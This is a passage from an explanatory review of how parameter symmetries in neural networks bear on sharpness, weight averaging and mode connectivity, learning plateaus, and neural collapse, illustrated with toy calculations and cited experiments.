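They correlate sharpness with the gap between test and training error, rather than with test error alone. A positive correlation means that sharper models tend to have a larger gap.

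| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, with each ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple networks with coefficients β | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 fine-tuned versions of BERT | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

The correlation is stronger in every row, which suggests that the attention symmetry had obscured a real relationship. But among the CLIP models, the sharpest generalised best, which is the opposite of what the flat-minimum explanation predicts. Da Silva and colleagues do not know why the sign of the correlation differs between tasks. Until someone can predict the sign, geodesic sharpness is of limited use for forecasting how well a new model will generalise.

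Theorists are also rebuilding the argument for flatness on this basis. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness only after merging equivalent weights, then derives smoothness of the function from flatness, and generalisation from smoothness. This derivation supplies a possible mechanism, but it does not settle whether flatter networks generalise better in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that a quantity can appear in a valid bound on the error and still correlate with the error in the wrong direction.

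### Whether rescaling is a gauge redundancy

The language of these measures is close to that of gauge theory. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, call the symmetries of attention heads gauge symmetries and divide the space of weights into sets of equivalent settings, one set for each distinct model. The comparison is apt for a trained network, because its outputs can't reveal which of the equivalent settings produced them.

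Training is different, as the toy network and its rescaled copy showed, and sharpness explains why. If the one-unit network starts with a = 1.1 and w = 1, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves its output from 1.1 to about 1.08, closer to the target of 1. A rescaled copy with a = 0.11 and w = 10 also starts with an output of 1.1, but one step with the same η moves it to about 0.10, so its error grows ninefold. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by 1 − η × sharpness, which is 0.8 near (1, 1) and about −9 near (0.1, 10). Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

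Ordinary sharpness therefore explains which of the equivalent settings gradient descent can reach and stay at. The choice of setting can also affect the function the network eventually learns. In the toy network, unit A could never contribute a negative amount under gradient flow, but its rescaled copy could, so two networks that began as the same function would learn different functions from data that require a negative contribution. In physics, by contrast, the choice of gauge can make a calculation easier, but a correct calculation gives the same prediction in any gauge.

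Engineers can remove this dependence by changing the learning rule. One of da Silva and colleagues' rulers gives a rule that multiplies each weight's slope by the square of that weight. With η = 0.1, it moves the original network to about (1.088, 0.989) and the copy to (0.1088, 9.89). The two networks are still rescaled copies of each other, and both output about 1.076. Zhao and colleagues describe several practical methods with the same aim. Path-SGD, from 2015, limits how far each step changes the products of weights along paths from input to output, because rescaling does not change these products. Natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher information matrix, is invariant to parameter symmetries in general, but only approximately when the steps are finite.

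Other methods use this dependence. In teleportation, an algorithm pauses training, moves the weights to an equivalent setting with steeper gradients or a different curvature, and resumes. Zhao and colleagues report that this can speed up training, and that moving to a setting with a different sharpness improved generalisation in experiments. The move leaves every output unchanged, so any improvement must come from the training afterwards.

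## Permutation symmetry and the averaging of separately trained networks

Swapping two hidden units changes neither a network's function nor the way it learns. The order of the units matters when someone averages the weights of two separately trained networks, which usually produces a network that performs badly even when both originals perform well. Permutation symmetry may explain this, and researchers have tested that explanation by building networks without the symmetry.

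### Why averaging fails

Averaging two networks with the same architecture means taking the mean of the two weights in each position. The result is a single network, so it needs half the memory and computation of running both networks and averaging their outputs. Organisations that can't pool their data could, for example, train separate networks and average them afterwards.

The toy network shows how averaging can go wrong. Its units A and B have incoming weights (2, −1) and (−1, 4) and outgoing weights 3 and −2. The network and its swapped copy both output 13 for the input (3, 1). Averaging them mixes A with B in each position, so both units end up with incoming weights (0.5, 1.5) and outgoing weight 0.5. For the same input, each unit's sum is then 3, and the output is 0.5·3 + 0.5·3 = 3.

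Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier, which compares the loss at the midpoint between two sets of weights with the average loss of the two networks:

L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)).

If the right answer is 13 and the loss is squared error, both toy networks have zero loss, their average has a loss of 100, and the barrier is 100. Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity when the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them.

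Separately trained networks may fail to average for the same reason as the toy network and its copy. Two networks may learn similar units, but their random starting weights determine each unit's position. This explanation is consistent with earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), which found that networks have linear mode connectivity if they share a short initial period of training or start from the same pretrained weights.

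In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues turned the explanation into a conjecture. As *REPAIR* (2022) restates it, no barrier separates the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) finds for a sufficiently wide network on the same task, once permutations are taken into account. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of this claim. In the weakest, some permutation removes the barrier between any two networks, but the permutation a network needs may depend on which other network it is paired with. A stronger version requires a single permutation of each network, after which no barrier remains between any two of them.

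### How Git Re-Basin matches units

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three ways to find a suitable permutation. One runs both networks on the same data and pairs units whose outputs are most alike. Another uses no data and pairs units whose weights are most alike.

Suppose a second toy network has two units, C and D. C has incoming weights −1.2 and 3.8 and outgoing weight −2.1, and D has incoming weights 2.2 and −0.9 and outgoing weight 2.8. The total squared distance between the two networks' weights is about 117 if A is paired with C and B with D, but only 0.18 if A is paired with D and B with C. For the input (3, 1), the second network outputs about 15.5, so the mean of the two networks' outputs is about 14.3. A network made by averaging the weights after swapping C and D also outputs about 14.3, whereas averaging them without the swap gives an output of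 2.5.

Pairing is harder in deeper networks. Reordering the units in one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the best pairing in each layer depends on the pairings in its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of pairings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. One of their methods therefore keeps the pairings fixed in every layer but one, finds the best pairing for that layer, moves on to another, and stops when no pairing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Their third method, which searches for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, produced the best averages but took far longer.

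All three methods removed the barrier for simple networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. For ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the barrier after matching fell as the networks became wider, and reached zero for the widest. For a network trained on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on different subsets of a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. One subset came mostly from the first 50 classes and the other mostly from the rest. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but averaging the originals' outputs worked better.

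These results support the conjecture, but failed matches would have been only weak evidence against it, because a better permutation might still exist. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 permutations of its hidden units, and researchers can try only a tiny fraction of them. By contrast, SU(3) predicted the omega-minus's charge, strangeness and spin, so experimenters knew what to look for.

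### What permutations leave out

Permutation symmetry alone does not guarantee that a matching permutation exists. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed by hand two good settings of the weights for which no reordering gives a low-loss line. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training finds, but it means that the conjecture depends on some tendency of training as well as on the symmetry. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to find linear mode connectivity early in training, although other researchers showed that a permutation found at the end of training can also connect the starting weights. We would expect that result if the random start largely determines which unit takes which role.

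Rescaling can also create a barrier. In the one-unit network a·relu(wx), the weights a = 1 and w = 1 compute the same function as a = 0.001 and w = 1000, but their average has a = 0.5005 and w = 500.5, so it outputs about 250 instead of 1 when x = 1. Permutation can't remove this barrier because there is only one unit. Zhao and colleagues proved in their paper on mode connectivity that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large in much more general networks, even if we can permute the last hidden layer.

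They suggest that such extreme pairs are rare in practice because training reaches only a small part of the set of minima. A more specific reason may be that gradient flow conserves w² − a². Training approximately preserves this quantity, and weight decay shrinks it, so two networks with similar starting weights and training settings should end up with similar scales.

Zhao and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture that allows curved paths instead of straight lines, for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. With two layers, the perfect solutions form two separate pieces. Swapping two hidden units moves a solution from one piece to the other, so a curved path can join any two solutions after a suitable permutation of one solution's hidden units.

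*REPAIR* describes another source of loss that remains even after good matching, a "variance collapse" in which the deeper a unit is in the averaged network, the less it responds to changes in the input. Averaging two signals of equal variance halves the variance if they are uncorrelated and preserves it only if they are perfectly correlated. Matched units are only partly correlated, so some variation is lost at every layer. Restoring each unit's variation to its original level lowers the barrier further, which shows that part of the barrier left after matching comes from weakened signals rather than mismatched units.

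### Two networks without the symmetry

Matching rearranges the units but leaves the symmetry in place. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) instead removed the symmetry in two ways and tested whether separately trained networks would then average well without matching.

Their fixed-weight design gives some weights random values that training can't change. In the toy network, suppose A's first incoming weight is fixed at 2 and B's second is fixed at 4. The swapped copy would have −1 as A's first weight, which the design forbids. Lim and colleagues chose a different random set of fixed positions for each unit, and in the widest ResNet they fixed about 6% of the weights. They proved that if all the fixed weights are zero and no two units in a layer have the same fixed positions, no reordering of the units preserves the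 pattern of trainable connections. In practice, averaging worked well only when the fixed weights were large, which the proof does not cover.

Their mixing design changes the activation function. It multiplies each unit's sum by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the sums of all the units in the layer. If z is the list of sums and F is a fixed random matrix, the layer's output is

s(Fz) × z, where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

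with the multiplication done separately for each unit. Suppose the gates in the toy network are s(z₁ + 2z₂) for the first position and s(−z₂) for the second. For the input (3, 1), the original order gives sums of 5 and 1, gates of about 0.999 and 0.27, and an output of 14.4. If A and B swap all their weights, the gates stay in their positions and the output becomes −1.9. Swapping is no longer a symmetry. Lim and colleagues proved that this activation function almost always lacks both the swapping and the rescaling symmetry.

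They then trained at least five pairs of networks of each kind and measured the barriers on test data:

| Network | Standard | Standard, after matching | Mixing design | Fixed-weight design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
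| Graph network, classifying research papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

A negative barrier means the averaged network did better than the two originals did on average. Guessing evenly among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so averaging two standard wide ResNets produced a network worse than guessing. With the fixed-weight design, the averaged network was almost as good as the originals.

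Lim and colleagues also followed the straight line from each network's starting weights to its trained weights. The training loss fell steadily along this line in 26% of standard ResNets, 87% of those with the mixing design and all 300 with the fixed-weight design. They then trained Bayesian networks, which estimate a range of plausible weights instead of a single setting. A common method approximates this range with one bell-shaped hump, although permutation symmetry produces a separate hump for every ordering of the units. A standard 16-layer Bayesian network reached 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing, while the fixed-weight version reached 55.2%.

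The fixed weights slowed training. Standard ResNets needed about 11 passes through the data to reach 70% accuracy on the training examples, whereas the most heavily altered ones needed up to 72.

### What else the redesign changed

These comparisons don't isolate the symmetry's effect, because the redesign changed other things too. Most importantly, both networks in each fixed-weight pair had the same fixed weights in the same positions. Averaging leaves these weights unchanged, and they can be much larger than the trained ones. Lim and colleagues describe fixed weights with a standard deviation of 1 alongside trained weights of about 0.03. In one layer of their MNIST network, each unit had 64 fixed and 448 trained incoming weights. At those sizes, the fixed weights would make up about 99% of the sum of the squared incoming weights.

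Sharing the fixed weights is reasonable, since they are part of the architecture, but it means the altered pairs lacked the symmetry and also shared large weights, unlike the standard pairs. A useful control would be a network with one hidden layer in which every hidden unit has the same fixed incoming weights and all the outgoing weights are trainable. Paired networks would still share large fixed weights, but swapping hidden units would remain a symmetry. If they averaged well, that would suggest the shared weights account for more of the improvement in the altered pairs.

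Among 10,000 small ResNets of each kind, pairs with the fixed-weight design were farther apart on average than standard pairs (0.0051 per weight compared with 0.0034), so the shared weights did not simply force training to the same solution.

Another experiment shows more directly that something besides permutation symmetry had changed. Lim and colleagues trained programs to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. One predictor treats the weights as one long list, so its predictions can depend on the order of the units, and removing permutation symmetry should help it. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies rose from 0.39 to 0.86. But two predictors designed to ignore the order of the units also improved, from 0.62 to 0.86 and from 0.87 to 0.94, even though permutations could not have affected their predictions. Lim and colleagues suggest that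 other symmetries, or factors unrelated to symmetry, may be responsible. The smaller number of trainable weights is an unlikely cause, because shrinking the standard networks to match made little difference.

Removing the exact permutation symmetry did not always remove the barrier. Giving each unit its own fixed bias should prevent swaps, since the biases can't move with the units. In the narrower ResNet, however, this produced barriers of 3.8 to 10.6, compared with 3.3 for the standard network. The mixing design also removes the exact symmetry, but in the wide ResNet it left a barrier of 1.492, more than half that of the standard network.

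The version of the mixing design used in the graph network suggests why. Lim and colleagues chose values for F so small that every gate would be close to one half if the sums were of ordinary size. Swapping two units would then barely change the output, so a close approximation to the symmetry could have remained even though the exact symmetry was gone.

### Units that stay interchangeable on the data

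Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, tested this possibility by training image classifiers that used the fixed-weight design with all the fixed weights set to zero, the case in which Lim and colleagues had proved that the permutation symmetry is absent. Averaging these networks without matching still gave poor results, and matching helped about as much as it did for standard networks.

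A network whose units have different connections lacks exact permutation symmetry, but it can keep an approximate symmetry on the kinds of input it actually encounters. If one unit has no connection to a particular pixel, it may be able to get the same information from a neighbouring pixel that nearly always has a similar value. Two units with different connections can then exchange roles without noticeably changing the output on real pictures, even though the exchange would change it on arbitrary inputs.

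Even when two units can exchange functions, one may need much larger weights than the other to compute the same function. Bürgin and colleagues define a function's realisation cost for a given unit as the smallest length the unit's trained weight vector can have while the unit computes that function on the data, or infinity if the unit can't compute it. Weight decay favours short weight vectors, and gradient descent often does too, so training should tend to assign each function to a unit with a low realisation cost for it. The cost of swapping two units is the sum of their squared realisation costs after they exchange functions, minus the sum before.

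One of their examples has inputs of the form (p, εp, q, εq), where p and q vary independently and ε is between 0 and 1. Unit 1 can use only p and εq, and unit 2 can use only εp and q. Suppose one job is to compute relu(p) and the other is to compute relu(q). Unit 1 can compute relu(p) with a weight of 1, but it needs a weight of 1/ε to compute relu(q) from εq. Unit 2 needs a weight of 1/ε for relu(p) and a weight of 1 for relu(q).

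| ε | Total squared cost if unit 1 handles p and unit 2 handles q | Total after swapping | Swap cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 198 |
| 0 | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

The connections are the same in every row. When ε is 1, the data contain two copies of each number and the units are fully interchangeable. When ε is 0.1, training strongly favors giving each unit the same role in every training run.

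Bürgin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a similar experiment. They generated pairs of random numbers and copied each number into between one and ten of a network's 20 inputs. All the fixed weights were zero. Separately trained networks averaged well when each number appeared in few inputs, but had a high barrier when it appeared in many.

Real images contain a lot of duplicated information, so missing connections alone rarely distinguish the units. Large fixed weights can distinguish them, because the trained weights have to supply the difference between the total a job requires and the fixed weight. Suppose each unit computes relu((f + w)x), where f is fixed and w is trained, and the two jobs require totals of 6 and −4. If the fixed weights are 5 and −5, the better assignment needs trained weights of 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2. Exchanging the jobs would require trained weights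 of −9 and 11, whose squares sum to 202. If the fixed weights were 5 and 5.1 instead, the sums for the two assignments would be almost the same.

### When averaging works

Large fixed weights distinguish units only if the weights differ in directions along which the data vary. When the data vary in only one or two dimensions, a wide layer inevitably has some units whose fixed weights have nearly the same effect. With more dimensions, every unit can differ clearly from the rest. Bürgin and colleagues say this is probably why fixed biases failed. A bias adds a single number to each unit, so the fixed parts differ along only one dimension.

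They tested this prediction by training networks with 64 hidden units on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 dimensions, always using large fixed weights. With 2 dimensions, many pairs of units had low swap costs, and averaging lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, and changing the data may also have changed the task's difficulty. But the exact symmetry was absent in all three cases, so its absence can't explain the different results.

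Even when matching units occupy the same positions, averaging two networks' weights may not average their functions, because ReLU bends at zero. Suppose a unit's sum for some input is 2 in one network and −2 in the other. The outputs are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1, but averaging the weights gives a sum of 0 and an output of 0. If both sums also include a shared fixed contribution of 5, they become 7 and 3, and averaging the weights gives an output of 5, which matches the mean of the two outputs. Bürgin and colleagues proved that this kind of error becomes negligible as the trained part of each unit shrinks relative to the fixed part.

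Large shared weights therefore help both by giving each unit a consistent role and by making it more likely that a unit is active for the same inputs in both networks. Because of the second effect, two networks averaging well is only weak evidence that their units have consistent roles. Bürgin and colleagues also checked the roles directly by comparing the outputs of units in separately trained networks and searching for the best pairing. As they increased the size of these fixed weights, pairing units in the same position became nearly as good as the best pairing they found.

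The same fixed weights also limit which functions a network can practically learn, so breaking the symmetry more strongly may affect what the units represent as well as their positions.

### Wide networks that need no matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that networks can keep their permutation symmetry and still average well without matching. They made standard image classifiers 16 or 32 times wider and trained them with strong weight decay. Averaging the ResNets without matching lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.7 percentage points, while averaging them after matching lowered it by 5.1 points. Randomly reordering the units before averaging did little harm.

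Ito and colleagues' explanation is that each wide network relies on relatively few of its units, and two networks mostly rely on different ones. Suppose a layer has four units, one network uses the first two and the other uses the last two, and all other weights are zero. Averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so each network's contribution shrinks to a quarter. The averaged network therefore acts like the two networks side by side, and its output is ¼(f₁ + f₂), half the mean of their outputs f₁ and f₂.

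Halving all of a classifier's scores doesn't change which one is highest, so the accuracy stays the same, but the predictions become less confident, which affects the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a suitable constant before measuring the barrier, which then approached zero as the networks became wider. When they reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned because the two networks' active units overlapped more.

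This finding counts against Ainsworth and colleagues' view that permutations are necessary to the explanation, at least for very wide networks. It does not show that matching is unnecessary in general, because Ito and colleagues tested fairly simple image classifiers and their method typically requires even wider networks than matching does.

### What removing the symmetry shows about its role

All four combinations of symmetry and averaging have now appeared in experiments:

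| Network | Exact permutation symmetry | Averages well without matching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet, eight times as wide | Yes | No |
| Very wide networks with strong weight decay | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed weights, all zero, trained on images | No | No |
| Large fixed weights, data varying in many directions | No | Yes |

Exact permutation symmetry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a barrier. Researchers might have concluded that the symmetry causes the barrier if they had tried the fixed-weight design only with large values, or that the two are unrelated if they had tried only zero values.

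Matching gives clearer causal evidence, though for a narrower claim. It reorders one network's units without changing the network's function, the sizes of its weights or its sharpness. In the wide ResNet, matching lowered the barrier from 2.640 to 0.509, so mismatched unit positions caused about four fifths of it.

Permutation symmetry helps explain why units with the same function were in different positions in separately trained networks. Random starting weights and gradient descent treat all the units in a layer alike, so nothing in the design favours one position over another for a particular function. Exact symmetry guarantees that the units are interchangeable, but the mismatch can occur even if they are only approximately interchangeable on the data, which may still be true after the exact symmetry is removed.

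If explaining an outcome means identifying what would change it, the best explanation of the barrier in standard networks combines this interchangeability with the random start. An engineer may be able to remove the barrier by training both networks from a shared start, which leaves the symmetry intact. Deleting a few connections can break the symmetry, but the barrier can remain unchanged.

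## Permutation symmetry as a proposed cause of learning stages and simple representations

Permutation symmetry helps explain why similar units end up in different positions in separately trained networks. In *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that this and other parameter symmetries also largely explain when the loss drops during training, how many of its units a large network effectively uses, and why later layers discard detail.

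Swapping two hidden units usually gives a different setting of the weights, but if the units have identical weights, the swap changes nothing. The network is then in what Ziyin and colleagues call a symmetric state. Borrowing terms from physics, they say the symmetry is broken when the units become different and restored when they become identical. These terms describe the weights, and the loss itself stays symmetric throughout.

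### Why identical units stay identical

Swapping two units also swaps their slopes, as in the toy network. If the units are identical, the swap changes no weights and therefore no slopes, so their slopes must be equal. Gradient descent then changes both units by the same amount, and they remain identical.

Suppose a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs has to copy its input, turning (1, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1). It can do this if one unit passes on the first number and the other passes on the second. If the units are identical, they both compute the same number, so the ratio between the outputs is the same for both examples and the network can't copy them both. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over both outputs and both examples, identical units can't get it below 0.5. They reach 0.5 when all eight weights are ½, which gives the output (0.5, 0.5)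 for both examples. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so training stops.

Now make the units slightly different. Give the first unit incoming weights ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the second unit ½ − ε and ½ + ε, and each unit outgoing weights that match its incoming ones. The loss is then ½(1 − 4ε²)², and gradient flow gives

dε/dt = ε(1 − 4ε²).

If ε starts at 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Time | ε | Loss |
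|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.488 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 0.183 |
| 8 | 0.493 | 0.0004 |

The loss barely changes for the first half of this period and almost vanishes in the second half, as the units come to compute different functions. Starting with ε a hundred times smaller would delay the drop by about 4.6 units of time, and starting with ε = 0 would prevent it. The symmetry causes the slow start. Reversing the sign of ε only swaps the units, so the loss depends only on even powers of ε and its slope at ε = 0 is zero.

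Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*. A network that starts in a symmetric state behaves at every step like a network with fewer weights. The example network has eight weights, but only four can vary independently when its units are identical. Unlike the conservation of w² − a², this result also holds exactly for finite steps, because the settings with identical units form a flat surface, as do the settings with a given softmax sum.

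They illustrated the trap with a ReLU network on MNIST. When some hidden units were identical at the start of training, neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam could escape the trap, and the outcome depended on how many units were initially distinct.

### How different units become alike

Engineers start training from random weights, so hidden units are almost never identical at first. The theory therefore also has to explain why training would move a network towards a symmetric state.

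Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, is one reason training can reach the symmetric state. In the copying task, this sum is 4 for the perfect solution but only 2 when all eight weights are ½. More generally, if two units have different weights, replacing both sets with their average always lowers the sum. Ziyin (2024) proved in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that training reaches the symmetric state if either weight decay or the randomness of the gradients is large enough.

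How much weight decay this takes depends on the data. Suppose the target for (1, 0) is now (0.6, 0.4) and the target for (0, 1) is (0.4, 0.6), so there is less reason to treat the inputs differently. With weight decay of strength λ, gradient flow gives

dε/dt = ε(0.2 − λ − 4ε²).

If λ is 0.1, the units remain different and ε settles at about 0.16. If λ is 0.3, ε shrinks towards zero and the units become identical. They still respond to what the two examples have in common, because the data support that part more strongly. The change at λ = 0.2 resembles a phase transition, such as the loss of magnetism when iron gets too hot.

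Ziyin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small fully connected networks and small transformers. More pairs of units became alike when the inputs were weaker, the training labels were noisier, or the function to be learned was simpler. As they widened a network with two hidden layers, the number of dimensions in its internal representation stopped growing if they trained it with weight decay or random batches. They suggest that many large networks are effectively much smaller than they look, which might help explain why they generalise.

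Ziyin and colleagues give a less developed account of randomness, which they call an intuition that still lacks a formal treatment. Gradients from different batches vary less near a symmetric state, so a network that drifts into such a region tends to stay there, much as particles can collect in the colder parts of a fluid.

### Drops in the loss

To test the link with stages of learning, Ziyin and colleagues trained a five-layer network to imitate another network with fixed random weights. Both had 64 tanh units per layer, and the trained network started with weights close to zero. They sorted its first-layer units by the size of their weights and tracked the distance between the two units in each of the 63 neighbouring pairs. The drops in the loss coincided with pairs of units becoming distinct. They repeated the experiment with square and sine activations.

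The theory predicts this coincidence, but so would other explanations. When the weights start near zero, the units start close together and have to separate before the network can compute anything complicated. Large networks normally start with more varied weights. To show that symmetry causes the plateaus, an experiment would have to remove the symmetry, keep the small starting weights, and check whether the plateaus get shorter.

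### Removing the symmetry from the loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang devised a simple way to remove such symmetries, which they named *syre*, short for "symmetry removal". They draw a list of small random numbers θ₀ once, keep it fixed, and train on

L(θ + θ₀) + (λ/2)|θ|².

This is equivalent to training the original network with weight decay that pulls each weight towards its own small random number instead of zero. Without weight decay, the shift would only relabel the weights and leave every symmetry in place.

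Take the second version of the copying task with λ = 0.3, and suppose the random numbers pull ε towards 0.01. The equation becomes

dε/dt = ε(0.2 − 0.3 − 4ε²) + 0.003,

so a network that starts with ε = 0 now moves away from it. But ε settles at only about 0.029, so the units remain very similar. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved that a random shift of any size almost certainly removes every mirror-like symmetry, provided the symmetries can be listed one by one, but that the strength of the effect depends on the size of the shift and on the weight decay. As Bürgin and colleagues found for networks with missing connections, the absence of an exact symmetry doesn't guarantee that the units have stopped being nearly interchangeable.

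For symmetries that come in infinite families, such as rotations, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang also proposed giving each weight a slightly different decay rate, although their experiments used only the shift. They recommended shifts about a hundredth the size of the usual random starting weights.

With the shift, the MNIST network escaped its trap, and the number of identical units at the start no longer affected the result. Removing the symmetry also helped a network that learned ten tasks in a row, each with the pixels of the MNIST digits shuffled differently. The standard network used fewer and fewer dimensions and became less accurate, while the shifted network maintained both its number of dimensions and its accuracy.

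In ordinary training, the method barely changed the accuracy of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 unless the shift was fairly large. So either this network seldom gets trapped in symmetric states, or getting trapped does little harm to its accuracy.

Another experiment measured how much symmetry contributes to a known problem in networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. The last layer gives less useful features than the layer before it, so engineers usually discard the last layer. On CIFAR-100, a simple classifier reached 46.8% accuracy with features from the earlier layer and 22.2% with features from the last one. Removing symmetries raised accuracy with the last layer's features to at most 32.5% and did not improve accuracy with the earlier layer's. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang conclude that symmetry explains about half of the gap, although 10.3 points out of 24.6 is closer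 to two fifths. They also note that symmetry can't be the only cause. They attribute the effect here to rotation symmetry in the last layer's weights rather than permutation symmetry.

### Neural collapse without permutation symmetry

In neural collapse, an image classifier learns nearly identical representations for examples from the same class, so it has about as many distinct representations as there are classes. The layer where this happens therefore needs far fewer dimensions than it has units. Ziyin and colleagues hypothesise that networks need parameter symmetry to learn such simple representations.

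Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, with and without the random shift, using the same strength of weight decay. They compared the inputs to the final layer for ten pictures from each of the ten classes. Representations of pictures from the same class were nearly identical in the standard network but varied noticeably in the shifted one. They infer that permutation symmetry is necessary for neural collapse.

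The experiment has the advantage of being an intervention, but it doesn't show that the symmetry is necessary. Both networks still concentrated most of the variation in a few dimensions, and the shift only narrowed the gap between these dimensions and the rest. Ten times as much weight decay made the difference between the two networks clearer.

More fundamentally, the shift leaves the network's own permutation symmetry intact. Swapping two units changes only the penalised loss, because their weights now decay towards different values. The shift removes the penalty's symmetry and moves the point towards which the weights decay, and either change could weaken the collapse. Neural collapse may be the best solution when large weights are penalised, as *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) argues for two common designs. In that case, a different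 penalty could have a different best solution for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

A control could separate these two effects by making all the weights in a layer decay towards the same nonzero number. This would move the target, but swapping units would still leave the penalty unchanged. If neural collapse also weakened in this network, the moved target would be a better explanation than the loss of symmetry. If it did not, the case for symmetry would be much stronger.

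In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Ziyin and colleagues also found that representations in the early layers tended to have more dimensions and more distinct units than those in the later layers. This fits their view that symmetry breaks in the early layers and returns in the later ones. But a layer whose units are copies of one another must have few dimensions, so the two measurements would move together whatever made the units alike.

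### Alternatives to the symmetry explanation

Ziyin and colleagues present their thesis as a hypothesis and discuss three ways it could fall short. One is that symmetry may not be enough by itself. In most of their examples, it has an effect only in combination with weight decay, random gradients or some other influence that favours simple solutions. In the copying task, for example, symmetry makes ε = 0 a resting point, but without weight decay ε grows from any other starting value. Weight decay is needed to make the resting point attract the weights.

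They also accept that symmetry may be unnecessary, since some of the same phenomena occur without it, but reply that an engineer who wants to produce neural collapse needs to know only one way of doing so. That is a reasonable defence of symmetry as a design tool, but it doesn't support the claim that symmetry unifies the theory of deep learning. If networks can reach the same outcome in several ways, someone still has to show how they reach it in ordinary training. The survey by Zhao and colleagues more modestly presents symmetry as a perspective that "complements existing theory of deep learning".

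Ziyin and colleagues suggest that topology might offer a deeper explanation than symmetry, one that covers what happens both with and without symmetry. Topology is the study of features that stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent, such as its number of separate pieces or holes.

### Learning rates at which units can merge

Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, derived a topological result from permutation symmetry. They treat each hidden unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so a layer is a cloud of points that moves during training. If two units are a distance d apart before a step of size η and d′ apart afterwards, then

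(1 − ηK)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK)d.

The number K limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. For gradient descent, K is the sharpness of the loss. If η is 0.1 and K is 4, the distance between two units can shrink or grow by at most 40% in one step.

The proof again relies on swapping. If two units are close together, swapping them changes the weights only a little, so the gradient also changes only a little. But the swap exchanges the two units' parts of the gradient, so those parts must be nearly equal, and the units move almost in parallel.

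When η is less than 1/K, two distinct units can't become identical, however many steps training takes. Above 1/K, the lower limit no longer prevents them from merging. The upper limit still applies, so identical units stay identical at any learning rate. Yang and colleagues proved that this also holds under Adam if the optimiser's running averages for the two units match. The theorem doesn't depend on the data or on the details of the architecture, so it is one of the most general predictions derived from a designed symmetry.

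Other researchers have found that gradient descent often increases the sharpness until it reaches about 2/η, twice the value at which merging becomes possible. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that the network first fits the data while its units stay distinct, and then enters a second phase in which it becomes simpler as units merge. They speculate that this second phase could be related to the delayed generalisation known as grokking.

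However, the theorem only establishes when units can merge, not that they will merge at a high learning rate. Even at a low learning rate, units can become too similar to be usefully distinct. If the distance between two units shrank by 40% at every step, it would be about 27,000 times smaller after 20 steps. The network would in practice have one unit fewer, even though the two had never merged. A network's effective size depends on such near-copies, and the topological threshold doesn't apply to them.

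Yang and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with a network of 1,024 hidden units whose starting weights lay on the surface of a sphere, which is a single piece with no loops and one enclosed hollow. The numbers of pieces, loops and hollows stayed the same when the network trained by gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.02, but changed with η = 0.5. The network learned to classify digits at both rates, so a failure to learn does not explain why the numbers stayed the same at the lower rate.

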